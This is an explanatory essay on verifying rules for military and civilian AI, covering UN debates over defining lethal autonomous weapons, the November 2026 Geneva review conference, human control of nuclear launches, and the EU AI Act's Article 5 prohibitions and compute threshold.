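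Each part of the definition had been in dispute. According to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, the experts were still divided in 2025 over whether to include the word "lethal". Sierra Leone wanted to remove it and argued, according to a United Nations meeting transcript, that the word has no basis in the laws of war. Those laws also protect people from being maimed and their homes from being destroyed. The 2025 draft kept the word but added that a weapon still met the definition if it could be used without killing anyone.

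The experts also disagreed about how closely the parts of a weapon must be connected. Earlier drafts referred to an "integrated combination" of parts. *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, a paper from the advocacy group Article 36, warned that the phrase could imply a single physical unit. An army might then avoid the rules by using a drone to find the target, a distant computer to select it and a separate gun to fire at it.

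The new wording deals with that problem but may cover too much. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The older wording left the station out because the battery can fire without the data, but "operating together" could include it. In a large network, the sensors and computers that contribute to an attack may change from hour to hour, so nobody could list the weapon's parts in advance. The group's chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

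The September definition covers only systems that both identify and select a target, whereas the earlier draft quoted by Article 36 covered systems that identify "and/or" select one. A system that finds 50 possible targets and waits for an officer to choose one may therefore fall outside the September definition, even if the officer always approves the computer's first suggestion.

### How an update could make a permitted weapon illegal

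Suppose an army buys 1,000 drones that use cameras to find military vehicles but carry out each attack only when an operator approves it. A software update could remove the need for approval, making the drones autonomous without changing their wings, cameras or explosives.

The September definition makes this case harder because it refers to what a weapon is capable of doing. If a drone counts as "capable" of attacking alone whenever its owner could delete the approval step, many existing drones are already autonomous. If only its current settings count, the same drone can move in and out of the category whenever someone changes them.

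Under the two-part approach, the updated drones would not necessarily be illegal. A different update might make them illegal, for instance by removing the limits on where they may attack, or by installing a new recognition program that often mistakes buses for troop carriers. The 2025 draft calls on governments to review any change that significantly affects how a weapon picks its targets. But each government would review its own weapons and decide whether to tell others how it reviewed them.

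Scharre and Lamberth point out that even if an army let inspectors examine its software, it could change the software after they left. An army could probably update 1,000 drones overnight, whereas the United States would need many months to add several hundred warheads to its submarines. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that continuous monitoring, or limits built into the hardware, might eventually solve the problem. Until then, they consider inspection a weak way to verify this kind of rule.

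A ban could also cover something that outsiders can see. Governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, including those a person steers. The 1987 INF Treaty similarly banned missiles with conventional warheads along with nuclear ones. A single photograph of a small armed drone would then prove a violation. But this would be a much greater sacrifice than the INF Treaty required, because armies now rely heavily on small drones, above all in Ukraine, and few would give them all up to get rid of the autonomous ones.

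Another option is to regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how close an unmanned warship may come to another country's ships. This could work at sea, but a witness to a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved it. Only the code and the records show that, and the attacking army controls both. If a drone hits a truck after jamming has cut its radio link, software must have guided it at the end, but an operator may have chosen the truck beforehand. Repeated attacks on civilians could show that a weapon is unlawful, but a person might have ordered them.

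### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva for five days in November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the experts' September report a sufficient basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporting states halfway through the conference.

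The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the text changed, though Løvold clearly wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which kept the two-part approach but no longer specified a binding treaty.

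No treaty specifically bans or restricts autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. At talks in Geneva, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". "Negotiate" was then changed to "elaborate", and the phrase was removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

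Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty on autonomous weapons will have to pursue it elsewhere. Canada did this with landmines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they might well stay out of this one too.

Stigma would help a ban on weapons that attack without an operator's approval less than it helped the mine ban. In a photograph, an autonomous drone looks like any other drone, so a government accused of breaking the ban could reply that an operator had approved the attack. Campaigners would need other evidence, such as leaked records or captured software.

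### Human control of nuclear launches

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would prohibit a much more clearly defined use. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was a political commitment without inspections or legal force.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in describing the November 2026 Shenzhen meeting, saying that a human must be involved in every military decision that uses AI, AsiaOne reported. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rest of his remark, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

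The two halves of that remark set different rules. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person may react too slowly. Taken literally, the first half would forbid firing those guns automatically, but the second would allow it, since one interception is hardly a major action. Bessent also used the Trump administration's broad term "super intelligence", so the rule could be as vague as Scharre and Lamberth's "no AI".

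A nuclear launch would surely count as a major action. But Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent named only Trump and Xi, so Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, appears to be outside it.

Outsiders could verify almost nothing about a country's limits on AI in nuclear command. A missile looks the same whether an officer or a computer can launch it, and Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably couldn't see whether such limits were in place. To prove compliance, a government would have to reveal how its launch orders travel, which would help an enemy plan a first strike. A violation might become visible only after a missile was in the air, and even then outsiders couldn't tell whether a person or a computer had ordered the launch.

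In the 1980s the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. The system it built, called Perimeter, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. Satellites could observe the system's rockets during tests but could not show whether people or computers would make that decision. Perimeter became widely known in the West only in the early 1990s, after Soviet specialists began to talk about it.

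A promise to keep humans involved can also mean very little. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles, recommends a response and gives the president six minutes to approve it. The president still makes the decision but has almost no way to check the warning. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the systems that inform it. The United States had promised more in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, which kept a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out.

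Verification may matter less here than it did for missiles, because governments have their own reasons to comply. No president wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. Secret cheating also brings less advantage, because an automatic launch system deters an enemy only if the enemy already knows about it, whereas a state with hidden INF missiles could reveal them in a crisis. The main motive for cheating is the fear that led to Perimeter, that an attack might kill the people who would order retaliation. A leader who feared this might secretly automate more of the launch process, although a secret system would not deter the attack.

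### What the European Union prohibits

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law with regulators to enforce it. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI completely, and a separate part imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The first eight prohibitions in Article 5 took effect in February 2025. They include bans on manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, scoring people on their social behaviour to treat them badly in unrelated matters, and predicting crimes from a person's profile alone. The newest prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

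Most of these bans concern what people do with a system, so the same software may be legal elsewhere.

| Rule | What stays legal | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion recognition at work or in schools | The same system for medical or safety reasons | Its use, including the place and the purpose |
| No harmful social scoring | A credit score based on relevant financial data | Its use, especially what happens to people with low scores |
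| No face databases built by indiscriminate scraping of photographs | A database of employees who agreed to take part | The database itself and records of where the photographs came from |
| No intimate images without consent | Images that the person explicitly agreed to | The output, together with evidence about consent |
| Extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training a model of any size | Records of the training run, and missing notices or safety work |

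The ban on emotion recognition works much like a cap of zero that applies only in certain places. Even one camera that judges whether pupils are bored is illegal in a classroom, while similar equipment may be lawful in a clinic. An inspector who finds such a camera in a classroom has strong evidence of a breach but still has to rule out a medical or safety purpose.

The ban on intimate images is easier to test than a ban on autonomous weapons. A regulator can give an app a photograph of a volunteer who has refused consent and see whether it produces a nude image. People can also discover fake images of themselves and complain, whereas the victims of a drone strike usually cannot learn what software chose the target. A general image generator is harder to judge, because a test may miss some instructions that make it produce forbidden material.

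A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is up to €700 million. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing these bans. They and the European Commission began a wider phase of enforcement on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports.

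### A threshold that forbids nothing

The EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold triggers extra duties for developers but doesn't ban or cap models above it. The threshold is ten times the limit on new models in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

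A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and falls below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and falls above it. The two finished models would be files of the same size. An inspector could count the parameters but could not read the amount of training data from the file, so the evidence would have to come from the developer's records, electricity bills or chips. By the institute's arithmetic, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 12 days to reach the threshold.

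An error near the threshold does limited harm, because it only affects whether a developer has to do extra safety work. If crossing 10²⁵ FLOP were itself illegal, a dispute over the number of tokens would become a dispute over whether someone had broken a ban, much like the argument over the range of Russia's 9M729 missile.

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers are stronger than any that chemical weapons inspectors have over a government, but the evaluation unit had only 36 people just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

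European regulators can demand records because the companies they supervise want to do business in the EU. No authority has similar leverage over the armies of the United States, Russia or China. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not restrict European armies' autonomous drones.
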